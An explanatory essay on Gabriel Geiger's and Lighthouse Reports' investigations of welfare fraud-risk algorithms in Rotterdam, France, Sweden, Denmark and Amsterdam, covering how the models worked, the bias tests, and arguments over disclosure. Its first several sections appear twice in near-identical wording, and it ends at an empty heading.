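# Gabriel Geiger's arguments for transparency and accountability in public-sector predictive algorithms

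## Who is Gabriel Geiger, and why does his reporting object to secret welfare risk scores?

Gabriel Geiger is an investigative journalist who reports on surveillance and on the algorithms that public authorities use to make decisions about people. He wrote weekly for VICE's technology site Motherboard, according to Dataharvest's *Gabriel Geiger*, a conference biography, and in 2021 he began working with Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates jointly with larger outlets. He led its investigation into the software European welfare agencies use to predict fraud, with a fellowship from the Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds journalism. The main result was "Suspicion Machines", a series that Lighthouse Reports and the American magazine WIRED published in March 2023. The investigation won a Philip Meyer award that year, according to DataFest's *Gabriel Geiger*.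 Geiger and his colleague Justin-Casimir Braun discussed it on the podcast Practical AI in December 2023. They later returned to the subject with another reporter in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), which followed the city's attempt to build a fair system.

Welfare agencies pay benefits to far more people than they can check. They have long chosen whom to investigate by following tips, drawing names at random or going through one group at a time, and since about 2010 many have added predictive software. Geiger names France as an early adopter, followed by the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Poland and Italy, in the Pulitzer Center's *How Denmark’s Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023). The software gives each recipient a risk score, which the agency uses to decide whom to investigate. Agencies have usually kept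 the software's workings secret. They argue that disclosure would help people cheat, or that the technology belongs to a company, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

At a freedom of information event, reproduced in full in mySociety's *How Access to Information can help us understand AI decision making*, Geiger explained why he and his colleagues chose to investigate welfare. American reporters had already examined the scores that courts use to predict reoffending. His team wanted to do something on a similar scale in Europe, and settled on welfare as a "quintessentially European issue". They also wanted to test a system themselves, to see whether it discriminated and whether it worked as its makers promised. After public records requests and long negotiation, Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of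 cities to give them enough material, so most of the series' information about the inside of a risk score comes from one Dutch city.

### How Rotterdam scored welfare recipients

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a predictive model to help it choose whom to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture first built the model, and the city took it over in 2018. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains how the model worked.

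The city began with training data, the past cases from which a model learns patterns, on 12,707 people it had already investigated. Each record had a label, "fraud" or "no fraud", which was the outcome the model learned to predict. About half the people were labeled "fraud", but the word is misleading because the city used it for honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

Each record also held 315 variables. Some were ordinary administrative facts such as age, gender and neighbourhood. Others included the length of a person's last relationship, how many emails they had sent to the city, whether they played sports, and caseworkers' judgements of their appearance or attitude.

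The software built decision trees from this material. Each path through a tree contains up to nine questions about a person, such as whether she is female. Each answer determines the next question, until the path ends in a value. Rotterdam's model used 500 trees, each built to correct errors left by the earlier ones. The model added up the 500 values and scaled the result to a score between 0 and 1. Officials then ranked all recipients by score and investigated those at the top.

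It is a little unclear how many people the city investigated using the model. Lighthouse Reports refers to the top 10 percent, which would be 3,000 people, but also gives an average of about 1,000 a year, and 1,000 to 1,500 in an appendix. These figures are compatible if the city skipped people it had recently checked and so went further down the list. According to the appendix, it might not investigate the same person two years running. The model was never the only way the city chose people to investigate. It investigated up to 6,000 people a year, and chose the rest at random or by theme, such as single men in a certain neighbourhood.

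Some people under investigation had to hand over bank statements and proof of address. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to check who lived there. Small errors could lead to lower benefits, large repayment demands or the end of benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes the case of Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61 whom the model selected in 2021. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her birthday. The city took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing.

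The model selected people for investigation but did not itself cut anyone's benefits. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, told the reporters that staff always assessed the people it flagged and decided what happened to their payments. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier investigation with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, found that hundreds of people with high scores had lost their benefits, though only after an official had looked at their cases. The direct harm of a high score is being exposed to an investigation, which can be bad for people even when it finds nothing.

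### What the audit tested and found

Lighthouse Reports obtained the trained model file, so it could run the model and see the scores. The team treated anyone in the top tenth of scores as high-risk, as the city's own code did, and applied two mathematical definitions of fairness.

The simpler one is statistical parity, the condition that different groups are flagged at the same rate. If *d* = 1 means that the model rates a person high-risk, and *G* marks membership of a group, parity holds when

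P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0).

To test the model for gender bias, the team left the training data unchanged and compared the share of women who scored above the cutoff with the share of men. A gap between these shares would not necessarily be caused by gender. For example, the women on welfare might be younger than the men, and the model might be reacting to their age.

Controlled statistical parity deals with that by holding a person's other characteristics, *C*, fixed:

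P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1, *C* = *c*) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0, *C* = *c*).

For this test, the team made two copies of the whole dataset. They set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and changed nothing else. The model then scored each person in both copies, so any difference between a person's two scores must come from the gender variable.

The two tests gave different results for gender. In the original data, women scored on average 0.01 higher than men. When the team changed only gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other characteristics associated with being a woman must have been offsetting part of the effect. In this controlled test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the original data, but that factor fell to 1.09 when the team changed every record to that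 of a parent with one child. Most of parents' overrepresentation came from characteristics that often accompany having children, such as a past relationship.

Language mattered more than either. About 20 variables concerned language, and a dataset in which everyone struggled with Dutch produced 2.22 times as many flags as one in which everyone was proficient. One variable was a numerical code for the language a person spoke. About half the people had the code 0, and the city told the reporters it did not know what 0 meant.

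The effects add up, though not in a simple way. The team built a "migrant mother" profile by giving everyone in the data characteristics related to migration, motherhood and money trouble, and compared it with a single Dutch man. The model was more than five times as likely to flag the mother. Averages can also hide larger effects on individuals, because men and women follow different branches of the model's decision trees. When Ceelie entered her own details into a reconstruction of the model, changing male to female raised her score from a little over 0.4 to 0.5123, several times the average effect, and her final score was 0.643.

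The tests have a few technical limitations. Some of the people in the controlled test could hardly exist, such as a recipient over 60 with a small child. The cut-off came from training data in which scores ran higher than among recipients at large. These problems don't invalidate the findings, because the team got mostly similar results when it repeated the tests with other cut-offs and with synthetic data.

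A more serious gap is that Rotterdam withheld the labels. Without them, nobody outside the city could tell how often the model had flagged people whose cases did not warrant it, or whether this happened more often to women than to men. A model can flag one group more often without making more errors about that group. If, to use invented numbers, 30 percent of parents and 15 percent of other recipients had broken a rule, a perfect system would flag parents twice as often and wrongly flag no one. Lighthouse Reports concedes this point in its list of limitations.

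The labels would not have settled the question either, because they record only what investigators found among the people they chose to investigate. The city had chosen many of them because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a group under review that year. If tips tend to uncover more violations than random checks do, and neighbours report women more often than men, the records will make women look more dishonest than they are. Only the labels of people chosen at random could answer the question, and Lighthouse Reports did not know which people those were.

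The training data underrepresented young adults, a finding that doesn't depend on labels. Age was by far the most important variable in the model, and being younger raised the score. People under 27 made up nearly 7 percent of the city's recipients, so a representative dataset of this size would have included about 880 of them, but this one included only 52. Scores fell steadily with age across the whole range, so the overall trend may rest on better evidence, but what the model learned about the youngest adults came from very few people.

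### The objections

The case against secret scoring consists of several independent arguments. Most appear in texts that Geiger co-wrote or that Lighthouse Reports published under its own name. The detailed figures on how much fraud there is come from the Danish article, which has only his byline.

In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), Geiger and his co-authors criticize the model for judging people on characteristics they cannot control. This is clearly true of age and gender. Lighthouse Reports also includes language skill, which is less convincing if taken literally, since people can learn Dutch and the law requires recipients to try. Language is better understood as a proxy, a variable that stands in for a protected trait, in this case ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect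 discrimination based on origin.

Dutch law does not forbid every distinction of this kind. The interior minister set out the test in answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2022). The distinction must serve a legitimate aim by suitable and proportionate means, and there must be no less intrusive alternative. A very accurate score might conceivably pass, but a weak one would have trouble because random selection serves the same purpose without using anyone's traits. Annika Jacobsen, who runs the data-mining unit of Denmark's Public Benefits Administration, disputes that random checks are gentler. She told Geiger that it may be "very violating" to look into random citizens when there are no grounds for suspicion.

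Another complaint is that the model gave people higher fraud risk scores for signs of vulnerability. Financial trouble raised the score. In tests of a migrant worker's profile, a caseworker's doubt that the person would find a job soon also raised it. Of the model's 315 variables, 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments. The software coded any written comment as 1 and a blank field as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" counted the same as a comment saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that a fraud model used their notes.

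The crude handling of comments is hard to defend, but there is an answer to the wider point. Rotterdam said that many violations happen because recipients must immediately report small changes in income or household through a procedure that many of them do not understand. People whose lives are in disorder may well make more mistakes, and the city argued that it is kinder to find a mistake early than to reclaim a large sum later. If so, a high score could be a decent sign that someone needs help with the paperwork. But the city used the score to select people for investigation, and I think the stronger form of the objection is that the same prediction would have done much less harm if it had led to a phone call.

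## Who is Gabriel Geiger, and why does his reporting object to secret welfare risk scores?

Gabriel Geiger is an investigative journalist who reports on surveillance and on the algorithms public authorities use to make decisions about people. He wrote weekly for VICE's technology site Motherboard, according to Dataharvest's *Gabriel Geiger*, a conference biography, and in 2021 he joined Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates jointly with larger outlets. He led its investigation into the software European welfare agencies use to predict fraud, with a fellowship from the Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds journalism. The main product was "Suspicion Machines", a series that Lighthouse Reports and the American magazine WIRED published in March 2023. The investigation won a 2023 Philip Meyer award, according to DataFest's *Gabriel Geiger*. He and his colleague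 Justin-Casimir Braun discussed it on the podcast Practical AI in December 2023. With another reporter, they later followed Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system of this kind in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025).

Welfare agencies pay benefits to far more people than they can check. They have long chosen whom to investigate by following tips, drawing names at random or going through one group at a time, and since about 2010 many have added predictive software. The software gives each recipient a risk score, which the agency uses to decide whom to investigate. In his article *How Denmark’s Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), Geiger names France as an early adopter, followed by the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Poland and Italy. Agencies have usually kept the software's workings secret.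 They argue that disclosure would increase fraud, or that they must protect proprietary technology, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

At an event on freedom of information, described in mySociety's *How Access to Information can help us understand AI decision making*, Geiger explained why he and his colleagues chose to investigate welfare. American reporters had already examined the scores that courts use to predict reoffending. Geiger's team wanted to do something on a similar scale in Europe, and saw welfare as a "quintessentially European issue". They also wanted to test a scoring system themselves, to see whether it discriminated and whether it worked as its makers promised. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam gave them enough material to do this, after public records requests and long negotiation.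 Most of the series' evidence about how a risk score works internally therefore comes from one Dutch city.

### How Rotterdam scored welfare recipients

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, it used a predictive model to help choose which of them to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture originally built the model, and the city took it over in 2018. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* gives the fullest account of how the model worked.

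The city began with records of 12,707 people it had already investigated. These were the training data, the past cases from which a model learns patterns. Each record had a label, "fraud" or "no fraud", which was the outcome the model learned to predict. About half the people had the "fraud" label, which is misleading because the city used it for both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes.

The model used 315 variables. They included administrative facts such as age, gender and neighbourhood, but also the length of a person's last relationship, the number of emails they had sent to the city, and whether they played sports. It also used caseworkers' judgements of a person's appearance or attitude.

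The software built decision trees from this material. Each tree consists of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is female. The answer to each question determines the next one, and the last answer determines a value. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, each built to correct errors left by the earlier ones. The model combined the 500 values and scaled the result to a score between 0 and 1. Officials then ranked all recipients by score and investigated those at the top.

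It is a little unclear how many people the city investigated using the model. Lighthouse Reports gives the figure as the top 10 percent, which would be 3,000 people, but also as about 1,000 a year on average, and in an appendix as 1,000 to 1,500. These figures are compatible if the city skipped people it had recently checked and moved further down the list, and Lighthouse Reports does mention in the appendix that the city might not investigate somebody two years running. The city never relied on the model alone. It investigated up to 6,000 people a year and chose the rest at random or by theme, for instance single men in a certain neighbourhood.

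Some people under investigation had to hand over bank statements and proof of address, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to lower benefits, large repayment demands or the end of benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61 whom the model selected in 2021. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her birthday, and the city took more than five months to close the case after finding no wrongdoing.

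The model selected people for investigation but did not itself cut anyone's benefits. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, told the reporters that staff always assessed the people it flagged and decided what happened to their payments. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier investigation by Lighthouse Reports with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, found that hundreds of people had lost their benefits after a high score, but those people had been investigated first. The score itself harms people by exposing them to investigation, which can be bad enough even when it finds nothing.

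### What the audit tested and found

Lighthouse Reports obtained the trained model file, so it could run the model and see the scores it produced. The team treated anyone in the top tenth of scores as high-risk, as the city's code did, and applied two mathematical definitions of fairness.

The simpler one is statistical parity, the condition that the model flags different groups at the same rate. If *d* = 1 means that the model rates a person high-risk, and *G* marks membership of a group, parity holds when

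P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0).

To test the model for gender bias, the team compared the share of women in the training data who scored above the cutoff with the share of men, without adjusting for other differences between them. A gap could therefore come from something other than gender, such as age, if the women on welfare were younger than the men.

Controlled statistical parity deals with that by holding a person's other characteristics, *C*, fixed:

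P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1, *C* = *c*) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0, *C* = *c*).

Here the team made two copies of the whole dataset, setting everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and changed nothing else. The model then scored each person in both copies, so any difference between a person's two scores must come from the gender variable.

The two tests gave different results for gender. In the original data, women scored on average 0.01 higher than men. When the team changed only gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other characteristics that differ between the sexes must have offset part of the effect. In this controlled test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to fall into the high-risk group.

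The team also examined parenthood, partly because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but when the team changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of this overrepresentation came from things that accompany having children, such as a past relationship.

Language mattered more than either. About 20 variables measured it in some way. When the team set everyone's Dutch to poor, people were 2.22 times as likely to end up above the line as when it set everyone's Dutch to good. One variable was a numerical code for the language a person spoke. About half the people had the code 0, and the city told the reporters it did not know what 0 meant.

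The effects add up, though not in a simple way. The team built a "migrant mother" profile that combined the traits of a struggling single mother with those of a recent migrant. The model was more than five times as likely to flag her as it was to flag a single Dutch man. Averages can also hide larger effects on individuals, because the trees send men and women down different branches. When Ceelie entered her own details into a reconstruction of the model, changing male to female raised her score from a little over 0.4 to 0.5123, an increase several times the average effect. Her final score was 0.643.

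A few of the profiles in the controlled test were implausible, such as a recipient over 60 with a small child. The cut-off also came from training data in which scores ran higher than among recipients overall. These problems don't invalidate the findings, because the team got mostly similar results when it repeated the tests with other cut-offs and with synthetic data.

More seriously, Rotterdam withheld the labels. Without them, nobody outside the city could tell how often the model flagged people whose cases did not warrant it, or whether this happened to women more often than to men. Flagging one group more often does not prove that the model is wrong about that group more often. If, to use invented numbers, 30 percent of parents and 15 percent of other recipients had broken a rule, a perfect system would flag parents twice as often without wrongly flagging anyone. Lighthouse Reports concedes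 this point in its list of limitations.

The labels alone would not have settled the question either. They record what investigators found among the people they investigated, and the city had chosen many of those people because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a group under review that year. If tips uncover more violations than other methods do, and neighbours report women more often than men, the records will make women look more dishonest than they are. The labels of people chosen at random would be the best evidence, but the team did not know which people those were.

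Young people were underrepresented in the training data, a finding that does not depend on the labels. Age was by far the most important variable in the model, and being younger raised a person's score. People under 27 made up nearly 7 percent of the city's recipients, so a representative dataset of this size would have included about 880 of them, but this one included only 52. Scores fell with age in every test, so the overall trend may rest on better evidence, but the model had very few examples from which to learn about the youngest adults.

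### The objections

The case against secret scoring consists of several independent arguments. Most appear in texts that Geiger co-wrote or that Lighthouse Reports published under the newsroom's name. The detailed figures on the amount of fraud come from the Danish article, which has only his byline.

In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), Geiger and his co-authors complain that the model scored people on characteristics they cannot control. Age and gender plainly fit that description. Lighthouse Reports also includes language skill, which is less convincing if taken literally, since people can learn Dutch and the law requires recipients to try. Language skill is better understood as a proxy, a variable that stands in for a protected trait, here ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high-risk by their language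 is indirect discrimination by origin.

But Dutch law allows some distinctions of this kind. According to the interior minister's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2022), the distinction must serve a legitimate aim by suitable and proportionate means, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve that aim. A very accurate score might pass, but a weak one would have trouble because random selection serves the same aim without using anybody's traits. Annika Jacobsen, who runs the data-mining unit of Denmark's Public Benefits Administration, disputes that random checks are less intrusive. She told Geiger that looking at random citizens, with no grounds for suspicion, might itself be "very violating".

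Another complaint is that the model treated vulnerable people as more suspicious. Money trouble raised a person's score, and so did a caseworker's doubt that a migrant would soon find a job. Of the 315 variables, 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments. The software recorded a comment field as 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if it was blank, so "shows desire to achieve results" counted the same as a comment saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that a fraud model used their notes.

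The crude handling of comments is hard to defend, but there is a reply to the wider objection. Rotterdam said that many violations happen because recipients must immediately report small changes in income or household, through a procedure that many of them do not understand. People whose lives are in disorder may well make more mistakes, and the city argued that the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more unpleasant the outcome for the person. If so, a high score could be a decent sign that someone needs help with the paperwork. But Rotterdam used the scores to decide whom to investigate, and the objection is strongest there, because the same prediction would have done much less harm if it had led to an offer of help.

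People also cannot contest a score they do not know about. In its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), the city's own court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, similarly concluded that recipients could not properly see what part the algorithm played in their selection. Yet the minister told parliament that, although a municipality need not announce an investigation beforehand, its officials must hear the person during it, disclose that an algorithm prompted it and explain how the algorithm works.

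Recipients could also ask for their scores. A man whom the reporters call Oran did so after winning a long court fight against a fraud accusation. He learned that the model had placed him in the top 15 percent, but that the city had selected him through a review of single men, not through the model. His case supports the demand for an explanation, since he went through the whole process without one. It is weaker evidence against algorithms, because an older method had selected him.

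According to Rotterdam's internal documents, the model was 50 percent more accurate than random selection, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face who reviewed the city's performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing". These assessments are less contradictory than they first appear. Random checks in Rotterdam found violations in about 21 percent of cases, so 1,000 random investigations would find about 210. If the city's figure refers to violations found per investigation, the model would find about 315, and the other 685 people would still be investigated without cause.

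Mitchell was looking at a ROC curve, which plots the share of violators that a model catches against the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives a diagonal line on which the two shares are equal. If the 1,000 investigations came from a population of 10,000, with 2,100 violators and 7,900 others, the 315 hits would be 15 percent of the violators and the 685 mistakes would be 8.7 percent of the rest. That point lies slightly above the diagonal. Both descriptions can therefore fit the same model, and Mitchell's is too harsh only if taken literally.

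The same calculation also supports the model, a point that gets little attention in the series. Random selection would have put 790 people per thousand through a needless investigation, compared with 685 under the model. Finding 315 violations at random would have taken 1,500 investigations rather than 1,000. Scoring may therefore have spared some people a needless investigation while concentrating the rest on young people, mothers and people with poor Dutch. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the city tested its model on past investigations, in which violations were much more common than among recipients at large. The court of audit also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods.

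Lastly, the reporters argue that the companies selling these systems exaggerate the scale of welfare fraud. Lighthouse Reports compares consulting firms' estimates of near 5 percent of benefits spending with 0.2 to 0.4 percent from some national auditors. Geiger's Danish article shows where such numbers come from. Its high figure is a 2011 estimate by the IT company KMD of "up to" 5 percent for Denmark. Its low figures are 0.39 percent for France and 0.2 percent for the Netherlands, and the Dutch one came from the broadcaster RTL, not from an auditor. The gap is wide enough to justify suspicion of the sales pitch, but it does not measure the exaggeration, because the figures cover different countries and years and KMD's is an upper limit. The low figures do not contradict Rotterdam's 21 percent, which counts people with any violation, however small, while the other figures are shares of spending.

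Scoring may pay for itself even if fraud is rare. The Danish unit selected nearly 50,000 cases in 2022, and only 8 percent ended in some form of punishment. Yet Geiger reports that the unit recovered €23.1 million on an annual budget of €3.1 million. An agency that looks only at its accounts has little reason to worry about the 92 percent of cases that ended without punishment.

### Rotterdam's response

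In 2021, Rotterdam insisted that the model estimated risk and did not detect fraud, according to the government's answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet (beiden GroenLinks) aan de Minister*, 2021). The city also said that an internal audit had found no protected grounds, such as nationality, among the inputs. But the model that Lighthouse Reports later tested used gender, which Dutch equal-treatment law protects. In 2022, the city added that it could not check every recipient within one or two years, that the model spared low-risk people an unnecessary check, and that an employee always did the investigating.

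By 2023 it accepted the overall findings of bias and told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before giving up the model. It now considered the Dutch-language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy. It doubted that any such model could be entirely free from bias.

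The city suspended the system in 2021, after the court of audit criticized it. By the time the Lighthouse series appeared, the city was selecting people for investigation at random while it worked on a replacement. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, wrongly dates the system's end to 2023 and credits it to the Lighthouse investigation.

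## What do Geiger and his colleagues want governments to disclose?

Lighthouse Reports could test Rotterdam's model because it had the training data, the model file and the code, which the newsroom calls the "holy trinity" of algorithmic accountability. At the mySociety event, Geiger said his team wanted "deep access to the code and the model files" of the systems it investigated. He also lists documents that reporters should request. But he does not seem to have said himself that the law should oblige governments to publish all this. Readers have to infer the wider demands, such as the one for outcomes broken down by group, from what his team asked for and what it listed as missing.

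### What each item lets an outsider check

With the code, an outsider can see how the designers built the system, including details that can't be learned from the scores. Rotterdam's code included a script for testing whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented among the high scores. The city's handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used it.

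How much else the code reveals depends on the type of model. Rotterdam's code was only the recipe for building its decision trees. The trees themselves were in the model file, so the team needed that file to see how each input moved a score. The French family benefits agency, CNAF, used a simpler method called logistic regression, in which the code itself contains the weights. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*, the agency's 2014–2020 model gave each characteristic of a household a weight between −0.81 and +0.89. It added the weights to get a raw score, *z*, and converted that into a risk score between 0 and 1 with a formula of this kind:

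risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Anyone with the weights can find oddities in such a model. A recipient who had emailed the agency within the past two months got a lower score, one whose last email was three or four months old got a higher score, and at five months the score fell again. The reporters treated a score of about 0.6 as the threshold for being flagged. Under the formula, going from 0.52 to 0.6 takes about 0.33 points of raw score, and a single weight can easily add that much, so the timing of an email could be enough to push someone over the threshold.

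The training data shows who is missing from it, such as the young adults whom Rotterdam had hardly ever investigated. It also shows which characteristics occur together. The French reporters acknowledge that not having this information limits their results. For example, having a child between 12 and 18 raised the score, while being over 34 lowered it. Many parents of teenagers are over 34, so the reporters' invented profiles may have scored higher or lower than real families do.

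To compare error rates, an outsider also needs a fourth item, the results of investigations broken down by group, which Rotterdam withheld. CNAF released totals for more than 700,000 investigations that its model had started since 2019. The household had to repay money in 35 percent of them, compared with about 15 percent of random investigations in 2016 and 2017. The years differ, but the gap suggests that the model was much better than chance at finding overpayments. The totals don't show whether single parents who had made no mistake were flagged more often than couples who had made none. An outsider would need the results of random checks for that, as in Rotterdam.

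### Requests and refusals

Geiger asks for the least alarming material first. He starts by asking a press officer what software the agency uses, what data goes into it and whether a company supplies it. His first formal request is for documents that should exist for any large IT project, such as the contract and the data protection impact assessment, in which an agency sets out the privacy risks. The second is for caseworkers' manuals, the full list of variables with their weights, and evaluations of performance. The third is for the code, the training data and the model. He says that an agency asked for everything at once will "just freak out", and that the early documents are worth having even if the later requests fail. The drawback is that three rounds could take 18 months, because Dutch authorities commonly take six months to answer.

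Geiger has taught his methods to other journalists. The Centre for Investigative Journalism's *The Keys to the Algorithm* (2023) announced a talk on how the team obtained and tested the Rotterdam model. In *Tips and Tools on Investigating Government Use of AI*, a masterclass for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, he advises reporters to find sources inside the institutions that work with these systems.

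Rotterdam's disclosure took a year and a half by Geiger's account and nearly two years by the team's. The city first released the code, the list of variables and its own evaluations. It handed over the model file in autumn 2022, after what the team calls "at times contentious negotiations". It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent an HTML file of charts showing how each variable was distributed. In the file's source code, the reporters found the real records behind the charts, which the city had disclosed by accident. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city asked the team to delete the data, but after consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the team decided to use it and delete it after publication. The accidental disclosure completed the only full "holy trinity" the team describes, although the labels were missing.

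An older Dutch system, the "fraudescorekaart" or fraud scorecard, was easier to reconstruct. It was a spreadsheet with a script that more than a hundred municipalities used over two decades, and it gave people points for factors such as driving a taxi or living in a poor neighbourhood. After four months of public records requests, the reporters had enough information to rebuild the calculation as a web page where anyone could enter their details, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. The national version had ended in 2020, but some municipalities were still using other software with the same scoring method. After the reporters contacted them, four said they would stop.

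Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* says that the French agency CNAF answered the first request in 2021 with code that had the variable names removed, and that an appeal failed. Two campaign groups, La Quadrature du Net and Changer de Cap, then persuaded the French commission on access to documents that the agency should release earlier versions. In 2023, CNAF gave Le Monde the full code of two old models, but again hid most of the variable names in the one it was using.

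Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, refused almost everything the reporters asked for. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* recounts a three-year effort involving dozens of requests, hundreds of emails and two court cases. The agency would not say how many people its algorithm had flagged, or whether it had trained the algorithm on random samples. As a test, the reporters requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it said they were confidential. The reporters eventually obtained the dataset behind a 2018 report in which an official watchdog had criticized the system. The dataset covered more than 6,000 people flagged in 2017. It included the outcomes, which Rotterdam and CNAF had withheld, but not the code or the model. The reporters found that women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a degree were more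 likely to be wrongly flagged.

### The reasons for secrecy

Försäkringskassan's main argument against disclosure is that it would help people cheat. The agency told Computer Weekly that details of the system could let people "bypass detection" (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*). The argument has some force where people can easily change what the model measures. It has very little where the model uses age or the number of children, and none against disclosing facts such as whether the training sample was random.

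A practical test also began in January 2026, when CNAF put the code of its new model online, with every variable and weight, while using the model to select cases. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the agency left out data on behaviour, such as logins and contacts, to reduce the risk of bias. These variables are also among the easiest to manipulate. The model still includes one behavioural variable, how often and by how much people lower the income figures that the agency has filled in for them. If such corrections raise the score, an honest recipient who has read the code might hesitate to correct a real error. Publication therefore has a drawback, but CNAF, which pays benefits to 13.8 million households, evidently thought it acceptable.

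A second argument against disclosure is that the code belongs to a company. The reporters met this argument less in Rotterdam, where the city had taken over Accenture's model, than others have elsewhere. Jake Hurfurt of the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, who spoke at the same event as Geiger, said that the supplier Xantura would not give its full list of variables even to the councils using its software. Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* reports that a privacy group in the United States obtained contracts that required tests of a fraud-detection product, but that agencies withheld the results as proprietary or confidential.

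Hurfurt accepts that trade secrets are a legitimate ground for refusing a request, and he wants to change the rules for buying such systems instead. That seems right to me, because a company can fairly complain if a government publishes information it had promised to keep secret, but the government did not have to make that promise. British law also requires a council to check for itself whether a score discriminates, and it cannot do so without knowing what goes into the score.

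Few welfare recipients will read published code, but others can read it for them. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* presents the old French code with a detailed technical analysis. For the French investigation, a single mother called Juliette typed her details into a prototype of the algorithm and watched her score rise. Such tools show how a system would treat certain facts, but not which facts an agency has on file. A woman called Tamara scored high when she filled in the scorecard herself, but the reporters could not know what one Dutch municipality had entered for her. People therefore need their own records and scores as well as the code.

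### Remote access as an answer to privacy

Privacy is a better reason for refusal than the others, but it applies only to training data and outcomes, which are records about individuals, and not to code or weights. A row with 315 details about one person might well identify them without a name, so Rotterdam had grounds for withholding its data, even if it failed to do so.

When a Lighthouse Reports team examined Amsterdam's fraud model, the city readily released the model, its code and its documentation. But European data protection law barred the city from sharing records of how the model had scored real applicants. Amsterdam and Lighthouse Reports got around this through remote access, which Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes as a first, to the team's knowledge.

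The reporters studied the city's code and wrote their own tests. They sent these to city officials, who ran them on the real records inside the city's systems. The officials returned only totals, in tables called confusion matrices. Each table shows how many people in a group the model rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly left alone and wrongly missed. The city supplied these tables for groups defined by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, at several stages of the project. The reporters could then calculate error rates for each group without seeing anyone's file. They published the totals along with their code.

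In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the team suggests that this approach could become a "template" for auditing public algorithms, but acknowledges that the work was slow and that the city could have sent wrong or even invented numbers. The team saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched unpublished reports, although these also came from the city.

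The team was more worried that Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own work. When officials reran parts of the analysis, they could not recreate the original split between the data used to train the model and the data used to test it. Some results also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall conclusions were the same. Outsiders cannot find out which version is correct without seeing the records.

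Totals also cover only the breakdowns that somebody requested. Separate tables for women and for parents do not show how the model treated mothers, and in Rotterdam combinations of characteristics produced the largest differences. The reporters would have to request another table, and very small groups could bring back the privacy problem. Some of the other weaknesses are fairly simple to fix. A city could keep a fixed copy of its data and code, and an independent body such as a court of audit could run the tests. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania went further and let researchers use the data underlying its child-abuse risk model, according to Morgan Currie of the University of Edinburgh, who spoke at the same event as Geiger.

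### Disclosure without accountability

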